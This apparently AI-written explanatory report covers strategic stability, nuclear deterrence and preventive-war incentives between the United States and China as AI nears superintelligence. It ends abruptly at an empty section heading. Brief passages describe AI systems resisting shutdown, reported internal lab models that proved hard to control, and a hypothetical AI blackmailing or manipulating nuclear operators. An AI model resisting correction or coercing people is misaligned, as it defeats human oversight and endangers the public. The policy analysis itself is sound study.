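# Strategic stability and escalation risk on the way from advanced AI to superintelligence

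## What is strategic stability, and why might the approach of superintelligence threaten it?

Strategic stability is a condition in which no state gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build arms in peacetime. The concept grew out of the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and analysts now apply it to the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). They worry most about the period before superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one government came to believe that the other would build superintelligence first and dominate it afterwards, it might act while it still could.

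### Deterrence and the two parts of stability

Specialists in nuclear weapons usually define stability narrowly. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) takes its baseline definition from Edward Warner, who represented the US Defense Department at the New START arms talks with Russia. He defined crisis stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, and arms-race stability as the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. Writers on AI extend crisis stability to cover the temptation to start a conflict with a cyberattack or sabotage, and arms-race stability to cover the race to build more capable AI.

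Deterrence and crisis stability both depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, that owning as many weapons as the enemy does not make a country safe. Wohlstetter observed that a single old atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles. Forces this exposed give both sides a reason to shoot first, because the attacker can wipe them out and their owner may lose them by waiting. Wohlstetter later added, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, that a force that can blunt a clumsy attack may look like preparation for a first strike unless its owner also has a strong second-strike capability.

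Defence against missiles and bombers is the standard example in discussions of arms-race stability. Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, recounts a Pentagon study that compared measures to limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack, including air defences, missile defences and fallout shelters. Kent, then a brigadier general, found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, and that enlarging the attack would cost less than the investment. Heavy spending on defences would have encouraged the Soviet Union to build more missiles without making Americans safer. US policy shifted towards protecting the forces that would retaliate.

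Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act. A state can deter an attack by punishment, which means threatening retaliation severe enough that the attack is not worth it, or by denial, which means making the attack unlikely to succeed. Karl Mueller applies both to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state could use denial to protect its AI programme by hardening or concealing its facilities. Punishment is harder because cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations can stay covert, and a state cannot credibly threaten to retaliate if it cannot identify the attacker.

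Even states that want only safety can frighten one another. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this as the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so they assume the worst and arm too. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that AI makes the dilemma worse, because a rival cannot easily see the datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters used to develop AI, whereas it can count missiles.

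Fear of this kind can lead to preemptive or preventive attacks, which people often confuse in everyday language. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes that the enemy is about to strike. It launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival has no plans to strike. Cold War planners worried mostly about preemption. The approach of superintelligence raises the question of prevention, because a government would fear for its position some years later.

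### From advanced AI to superintelligence

Advanced AI means the strongest systems of the present and near future, short of superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Writers define the AGI threshold somewhat differently, and Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* calls it unknown and potentially unknowable. This is a problem for any policy that depends on noticing when a rival has crossed it.

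Superintelligence might follow AGI slowly, or it might follow quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI and progress speeds up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AI systems helping engineers to build a better system, which then contributes more to the next one. The gains may extend to the design and manufacture of chips. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, more than half of the AI experts who answered gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice.

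Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. It does not require malice. A system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so a very capable AI with slightly wrong goals would have reason to resist being switched off.

### Five problems for national security

RAND researchers have sorted the dangers of AGI into five problems, which Jim Mitre and Joel Predd set out in a paper of February 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented them to a US Senate subcommittee the following month:

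1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive weapon. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot mount one in return.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI might alter the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it at scale and the advantage moves, say, from forces that hide to forces that search. Past military innovations suggest that adopting a technology well counts for more than inventing it first.
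3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons, such as virulent malware. Knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is still not the same as building one, Mitre notes, though AI agents may come to help with the practical tasks too.
4. Artificial entities. AGI might act with so much autonomy that it amounts to an independent actor on the world stage, with loss of control as the extreme case.
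5. Instability. The pursuit of AGI might itself bring on conflict, as countries and companies race to dominate the technology.

Unlike the rest, instability can arise without a working AGI. Mitre told the senators that what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology. A government that expects its rival to acquire a wonder weapon has the same motive to attack whether or not it is right. For instance, analysts dispute whether any AI could disarm a nuclear power, but a leader who feared this might attack before they settled the question.

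### Why the transition is dangerous in its own right

The balance of power between states usually shifts over decades, as one economy outgrows another. An intelligence explosion could make this shift much faster and give one state a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or coerce all others without unacceptable losses. Rendall and colleagues point out that states that feared such an outcome have gone to war to prevent it. A rising state's promises do little to reassure others, because it cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later. Theorists call this the commitment problem.

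Governments would also have trouble telling how far the shift had gone. Rendall and colleagues observe that present methods of assessing AI are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may draw different conclusions from the same evidence about who is ahead. Both might enter a war expecting to win. One of them might already have lost control of its networks to a secret cyberattack without knowing it.

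Kreps sees this uncertainty as the main danger, more than anything AGI could do once it exists. Kreps compares the "pre-AGI zone" to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's capabilities and limits and stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. To reduce the danger, Kreps proposes getting through the zone quickly and openly, with enough published test results and information about computing power for rivals to follow each other's progress. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, thinks speed is itself the problem because companies in a hurry cut corners. Brundage believes they are already doing so, since outside testing before a model's release now takes days or weeks, while some firms used to hold models back for many months.

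In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps rather than at a single moment. He thinks these steps will come at different times in different fields, with years of validation and manufacturing between a discovery and any usable advantage. On that view, the temptation to attack stays weak because neither side ever faces a rival with an overwhelming lead. Mazarr also finds little sign that leaders in Washington or Beijing expect such a moment. But he grants that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and that one clear threshold along the way could change how leaders weigh an attack.

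### Where AI stands in late 2026

Much of this debate depends on how fast AI is advancing, and in late 2026 the pace is very fast. AI systems now work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the leading laboratories' code. At Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

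METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure how this affects the pace of research. It studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports the main figures. On a score that combines many tests, Anthropic's internal models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, or roughly 29 points a year instead of 15. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute (the processing power used to make a model) could not explain the jump, though the public version of the report omits the evidence for this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but called the guess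 very uncertain. A foreign intelligence service, without the access Anthropic gave METR, would have much less to go on.

The report greatly changed the forecasts of at least one group, the AI Futures Project. The project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9, added to the old rate of 1). They all now think that, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially, 2027 will probably bring a superhuman AI researcher, which roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all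 tasks before 2028.

These dates have moved back and forth. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In the spring the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, barely changed their dates. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that they inferred from METR's report three months later. The November forecast could prove just as unreliable, and it relies heavily on one study of one company. Still, their simpler calculations, which extend various recent trends, mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, which are close enough that governments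 have to plan for them.

Outsiders also see only part of what the laboratories have. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November 2026, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees want to keep future models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

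Mills's sources are anonymous, but the practice they describe is on record. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, August 2026) quotes a company report on an unreleased model that Anthropic was using heavily for its own work and had no plans to sell. The model's advantage over the best released model was modest then. Mills's sources describe a much wider gap three months later.

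A government that judged American AI by the products on sale would therefore underestimate it, while a suspicious one might overestimate it. This weakens Kreps's proposal, which depends on both speed and openness. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years off. The new evidence weakens Mazarr's case less, because it suggests that research is accelerating but gives little indication of how long armed forces would need to turn the results into usable power.

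### How proliferation, racing and escalation feed one another

Three pressures recur in the literature, and each can make the others worse: the spread of powerful AI to more actors (proliferation), the race between rivals, and the escalation of crises.

Racing encourages proliferation because security measures slow companies down. Brundage judges that the leading companies are far from ready to stop a determined state from stealing their work. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the trained model itself. Theft on that scale would shrink American companies' lead over Chinese ones and give companies another reason to speed up.

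The race in turn makes crises harder to contain. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believes this and sees that it is behind may treat a dispute over something else as its last good chance to act. One such dispute could be over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Proliferation adds to the risk because more groups could then stage a cyberattack or a deception that each rival blames on the other.

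Hostility then intensifies the race, as governments want more military AI and companies find it harder to refuse them. In early 2026 the Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over safety limits. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

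Progress on one of the five problems may also aggravate another, as Mitre said in a talk that NSI (2025) summarised under the title *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*. For example, a laboratory that uses secrecy to protect its models from theft slows their spread, but it also leaves a rival government guessing about what the laboratory has.

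## Could superintelligence let one state disarm or dominate a nuclear rival?

A lead in AI would give the United States or China a decisive advantage over the other only if it took away the other's second-strike capability or made nuclear weapons matter less. Otherwise the weaker state could still retaliate for a serious attack by destroying the stronger state's cities. Writers disagree about whether superintelligence could do either, and they argue mostly from physics, engineering and Cold War history. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out both sides and concedes that nobody yet has the evidence to decide between them.

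### The case for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bold version of the claim in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and had 292 dead, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and had 20,000 to 50,000 dead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead, and that a lead of months might be enough after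 a fast intelligence explosion.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner believes the leading state could disarm a nuclear power too. Better sensors would find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate and sabotage its forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile it had left.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes between two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overturned the nuclear balance as well, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Subnuclear dominance is easier to imagine, and it would gravely threaten the many countries that have no nuclear weapons. A decisive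 advantage over China, Russia or the United States would require a strategic monopoly.

Two detailed assessments conclude that superintelligence is unlikely to let one state disarm or dominate a nuclear rival. The political scientist James Fearon wrote one, which appears in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, published the other in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and later explained their argument on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Lalwani said on the podcast that a state could defeat a rival's second strike by destroying the weapons, keeping launch orders from reaching them, or stopping the missiles in flight.

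### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles for vessels so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic detectors that register a steel hull, and satellite radar that picks up a submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests that satellites scanning the sea with lasers might also detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, even stationary ones. But Pimpale accepts that satellites would give only occasional sightings, and that an attacker would need underwater drones to follow a submarine continuously.

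Those drones are a weak point in the plan because they have little room for batteries and cannot send messages far without revealing themselves. Horowitz judges that watching even the British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI. The defender can also sabotage sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the great powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could hunt them.

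From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. But Winter-Levy says the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a disarming strike that missed even one submarine would fail.

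Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks on which Russia and China partly rely, look more vulnerable. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI is well suited to sorting through them. In most published models, an attacker does not need a launcher's exact position because it bombards the whole area where the launcher might be. Narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed per launcher.

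The defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy trucks, and moving launchers at night or under cloud. Horowitz adds that locating a launcher helps the attacker only if a weapon arrives before the launcher moves, and that the attacker has to do this for every launcher at about the same time.

### Stopping the missiles in flight

A good missile defence would make a first strike easier because the attacker would not need to destroy all of its rival's weapons. But such a defence would be hard to build on the scale needed against Russia or China. It would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, separate warheads from decoys, and hit the real ones, in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

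Pimpale thinks AI could remove the obstacle of cost. The argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defence loses any spending contest, as Kent found in the Pentagon study of the 1960s. But if AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, and the price of an interceptor fell to $100,000, a rival without comparable AI would still pay $1 million per missile and would lose the contest instead. Pimpale points out that research and development make up 28–48% of spending at two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, and sales and administration another 21–22%. On this view, a leading state could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit by the mid-2030s.

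This is a serious challenge to the sceptics, who often assume that today's prices will last. But it holds only if the rival stays far behind in AI for the years it takes to build and launch the system, and doesn't use its own AI to make cheaper missiles. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors, and they can be simple.

A perfect shield against ballistic missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans on its own, and Fearon thinks worry about American missile defences was one reason. A state that feared for its deterrent could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory and hide them there. Fearon suggests that if traffickers can bring in huge quantities of drugs, a government could bring in a few bombs. He also notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.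 Hiding bombs this way would preserve deterrence, but a world in which states hide nuclear weapons in each other's cities would be extremely dangerous.

### Attacking nuclear command and control

An attacker might target the network that detects attacks and carries launch orders rather than the weapons themselves. The US network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and also the hardest to assess. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos, a recent model that is very good at finding software flaws, and suggests that attackers could use such flaws to delay or confuse a rival's warning systems, though probably not to take them over.

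Fearon's answer is to air-gap the systems rigorously, keeping them physically separate from outside networks. Where radio is unavoidable, he would add strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. An intruder would also have to stay inside the network until the day of the attack, and the owner might discover the intrusion and take it for the start of a war. The effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the operators restored contact.

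Cutting off a state's leaders from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were killed, although accounts of how it worked differ.

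Fearon admits that these precautions, including an air gap, would fail if an AI could quickly brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system or the country's leaders. He considers this fanciful, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among anyone's top five problems if it happened.

### Making nuclear weapons matter less

Superintelligence might make the leading state so rich, or give it such effective non-nuclear weapons, that it could dominate its rivals without disabling their nuclear forces. Before 1945 this would have been reasonable to expect, because a larger economy could support a larger army, which could usually conquer a smaller one.

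Fearon argues that nuclear weapons broke this connection, because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over it at about 1,000 to 1. Yet the two countries have been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and they could not safely invade.

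Fearon compares pre-nuclear conflicts to wrestling matches, in which size, strength and skill decide the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or, at the extreme, by using a few nuclear weapons. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and it will go higher if it cares more about what is at stake. A government fighting for its survival would probably outbid one that only wants a concession. AI could make a country far stronger militarily without making its leaders more willing to lose a city.

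The argument covers vital interests, and Fearon does not stretch it further. He expects that the first country to use AI well on the battlefield could take territory from states without nuclear weapons, or land that a nuclear power values less. He also thinks that better targeting could help China to disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. AI could therefore change who wins an important war even if no nuclear power could conquer another. (Among the consequences of AGI for security, Fearon worries more about terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction.)

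### What no amount of intelligence can supply

Countermeasures to particular weapons are only part of the sceptical case. An optimist about AI can always reply that a superintelligence would find a way around them. Fearon therefore asks what an AI could not do, however intelligent it was:

- Break the laws of physics. A superintelligence will not travel faster than light, for instance.
- Predict a random choice. A general who picks a line of attack by tossing coins in private cannot give away the choice in advance, because it does not exist until the coins land.
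- Forecast complex events without the necessary information. Whether a war will break out in a given year depends on a vast number of interactions that nobody can observe, and more computing power does not fill the gap.
- Make large organisations act on a good idea at once. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another.

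A disarming first strike runs into all of these except the first. The attacker must find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores together, and thousands of pieces of equipment must work as planned. Air traffic control is also very complicated, but its operators see every day whether it works, while a first strike happens only once and can't be rehearsed against the real target. Simulations could make the attacker's estimate look precise, but they would rest on guesses about the defender's secrets. Fearon doubts that anyone could tell a good estimate from a badly misleading one.

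Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. He concentrates on sensor fusion, which combines readings from many kinds of sensor into one reliable picture. As Fearon summarises the argument, results in theoretical computer science show that the fusion needed for a successful first strike may be impossible for any computer, and the defender can make the problem harder at will by adding decoys. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Such results usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, so an approximate picture that exposes most of a force might still be possible.

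Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks AI could act as a "fog of war machine" that improves deception and so allows deterrence to hold. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "fog of war machine" among possible superweapons because a state could use it to hide its own intentions. Both views may be right, since deception protects a weaker state's missiles but also makes a crisis harder to interpret.

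Rendall and colleagues object that a threat is not necessarily improbable because it is hard to conceive of. They write that people asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon reasonably replies that if AI is assumed to have every power that physics allows, the only policy worth discussing is destroying all AI research immediately. Racing would make no sense on that assumption, Fearon argues, because no government could be trusted with such power. This makes the assumption useless for planning, but it does not show that the assumption is false. The sceptics' case is stronger against methods of attack that people can now describe than against those that nobody has thought of.

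### How many launchers would survive?

An attacker that is very likely to destroy any given launcher may still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 200 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two survive. For a 90% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker's chance of missing any given launcher would have to be no more than about 1 in 1,900.

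If each surviving launcher fires one missile and missile defence stops nine in ten, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 13% to 82%, the same effect as cutting the force from 200 launchers to 20. This is why Pimpale's cheap interceptors would matter even if they were far from perfect, and why small arsenals are the most exposed. The attacker would still face a nearly one-in-five chance of losing at least one city.

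All these figures assume that each launcher survives or fails independently of the others. That assumption fails if a single flaw can disable them all. Suppose the attacker relies on one cyberattack that has a 99% chance of permanently disabling all 200 launchers and otherwise leaves all of them able to fire. The average number left is still two, but the chance of disabling every launcher rises from 13% to 99%. An attacker therefore has good reason to look for a flaw that every launcher shares, and a defender to vary the equipment and communications across its force.

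The attacker's systems may also share a flaw. If there is a 5% chance that the defender has secretly learned to fool the attacker's sensors altogether, the average number of survivors in the original example rises from two to about twelve. Fearon says nobody could estimate a probability like that 5%, because the only real test is the war itself.

Whether two surviving launchers are enough to deter an attack is a political question. Winter-Levy explains that most academic theorists think they are, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. US policy has long followed a different approach, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to reduce the damage makes American threats more believable. Those who accept damage limitation will see military value in AI even if it falls well short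 of making a disarming strike possible.

### Why partial gains are dangerous

A 13% chance of complete success gives an attacker strong reason to hold back. But by the same calculation, a defender that waits to be hit can expect to lose 198 of its 200 launchers, so it has a strong reason to fire as soon as its radars show incoming missiles.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that as AI makes it easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, a strike with little risk of retaliation becomes more feasible. Every nuclear power then has to assume that its own weapons are less safe, and it moves towards hair-trigger alert, where it must take even ambiguous signs of attack seriously. The paper also warns that fast autonomous weapons might knock out command posts or the nuclear weapons themselves, and that reliance on AI in military decisions could leave leaders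 too little time to correct an error or use a hotline.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would give a state a decisive advantage. They suggest that a state might have to be many steps ahead, and illustrate this with a hypothetical leader at capability level 30 and a rival at level 15. Such a gap would be hard to keep open while the rival can steal the leader's models, train its own on their outputs, or sabotage the leader's work. But they think AI could destroy the nuclear balance without leaving anyone dominant afterwards.

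Fearon largely accepts this danger. He agrees that AI could reduce the damage an attacker expects from retaliation, and that efforts to restore deterrence would bring risks as well as costs. Some would make accidents more likely. For example, trucks carrying nuclear weapons would crash more often if they drove faster, and a government that fears for its communications may let junior officers decide whether to launch. Fearon differs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly on timing. He expects threatened states to repair their forces, while they emphasise what could happen if a race leaves those states no time to do so.

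Winter-Levy argues that timing depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how fast the threatened state adapts. Big construction projects, such as thousands of interceptors or an ocean full of sensors, are visible and give a rival years of warning, but software that extracts more from intelligence already on file is hidden. If one side's analysts suddenly became able to follow most of the other's launchers, the other might not know it needed to move them differently. The acceleration of AI research in 2026 makes this hidden progress the more pressing concern, although the attacker would still need weapons that could reach all the launchers in time and a leader willing to trust the software.

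### Real and believed advantage

A state's leaders, or its rival's, can be wrong for years about whether its attack would work. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people trust a new technology too much during an early "hype period" and too little once it has improved. With nuclear forces, the early period is more dangerous because an attacker might trust a targeting system that does not work, and a defender might put its missiles on alert against a threat that does not exist. Horowitz expects governments that are confident in their second strike to avoid risky uses of AI, while those that doubt it may automate warnings or hand over launch authority in advance. However, faster detection of a real launch could help by giving leaders extra minutes to think.

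Doubt should usually deter a potential attacker. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Acting on this would mean launching hundreds or thousands of warheads based on a system that nobody had tested in war. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when the military risk was much smaller. Fearon also thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

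The same uncertainty is less reassuring to the defender, which cannot test the enemy's first strike either and so cannot prove that enough of its weapons would survive. If its experts also believe that the rival's AI is improving quickly in secret, they may advise the government to assume the worst, and the government might then consider an attack of its own.

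## When would a state attack a rival's AI programme rather than fall behind?

A government that fears a rival's AI can try to catch up, steal the technology, negotiate, or accept a weaker position instead of attacking. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that the AI race leads to war only if leaders acquire a motive to use force and then decide it is worth the risks. Theories of preventive war explain how this can happen even when both governments would rather avoid fighting.

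### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing in advance to roughly the division that a war would produce. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such a deal. (This is the same James Fearon who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power.)

One reason a state might attack is that each side has secrets about its own strength and a motive to mislead the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence, but Russia would not have believed Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. A government with a secret AI cyberweapon would face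 the same difficulty, because demonstrating the weapon would help its rival repair the flaw it exploited.

The other reason is the commitment problem, which arises even when both sides agree about who is stronger. No higher authority can hold a rising state to a promise of restraint, so the declining state may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon stresses that the declining state may fear the terms it would later have to accept in peacetime, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

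Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, though it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

### The commitment problem in a simple model

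In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, which can be thought of as a year. The prize stands for whatever they dispute, such as territory or influence. Each year the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize every year from then on. Four numbers determine what happens:

- p is the rising state's chance of winning a war today, so the declining state's chance is 1 − p.
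- Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance next year, after which the odds stay the same.
- c is the declining state's cost of war per year, as a share of the prize.
- δ is the weight on the future. A prize next year is worth δ times as much as the same prize now, so a prize of 1 every year for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ).

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 1 − p − c a year, which is worth

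(1 − p − c) / (1 − δ).

If it waits, the rising state will offer it just enough to prevent a war at the new odds, which is 1 − p − Δ − c a year. The most the rising state can do to make up for this is to give away the whole prize this year. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(1 − p − Δ − c) / (1 − δ).

The declining state prefers war to any peaceful offer when the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and cancelling terms gives

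δΔ > (1 − δ)(p + c).

Suppose δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the threshold for Δ is 0.07/0.9, or about 0.08. War becomes rational if the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump from 50% to more than 58%. The threshold is this low because the loss of power is permanent, while the rising state can offer full compensation only this year.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism can explain coups and civil wars. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in one period exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets as much as it could secure by fighting. In Powell's model, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings from avoiding war, so it has more to lose by fighting. If δ and p stay the same and war destroys a fifth of the prize, the threshold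 rises to about 0.33.

The threshold can quadruple when the other side makes the offers, so it can't be used to forecast when a real government would attack. But the speed of the shift matters in both versions. With the first set of numbers, a rise of 30 percentage points in a single year leads to war. If the same rise takes ten years, at three points a year, the rising state can offer enough each year to keep the peace.

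### Why nuclear weapons rule out total war but not every attack

The formula fails when war is very costly. It assumes that the declining state can still get something next year by threatening to fight, and the threat is empty if fighting would leave it worse off than surrendering everything. Once c is larger than 1 − p, war costs more than the declining state could expect to win. With p = 0.5, no shift in power makes war worthwhile if c is above 0.5. (The limit is already 0.4 if the rising state offers the whole of this year's prize.)

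The United States or China would lose far more in a nuclear war than it could gain, so rational leaders would not start a total war to stop the other's AI programme. However, a country would lose far less by launching a cyberattack or striking a few data centres, provided that the conflict stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government might expect to keep such a conflict limited because its victim would also want to avoid nuclear war.

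A limited attack would probably delay the rival's programme without ending it. Suppose that Δ is 0.3 and δ is still 0.9. Delaying the shift by one year is then worth 0.27 of a year's prize to the attacker, and delaying it by three years is worth 0.73. Suppose also that the attacker would lose 10 times a year's prize, the value of holding the whole prize for ever, if the attack escalated to nuclear war. A 2.7% chance of escalation would cancel the benefit of a one-year delay, and a 7.3% chance would cancel that of a three-year delay. The attacker therefore needs either a long delay or strong grounds for thinking that the victim will not escalate, which is why deniable methods are attractive.

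### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

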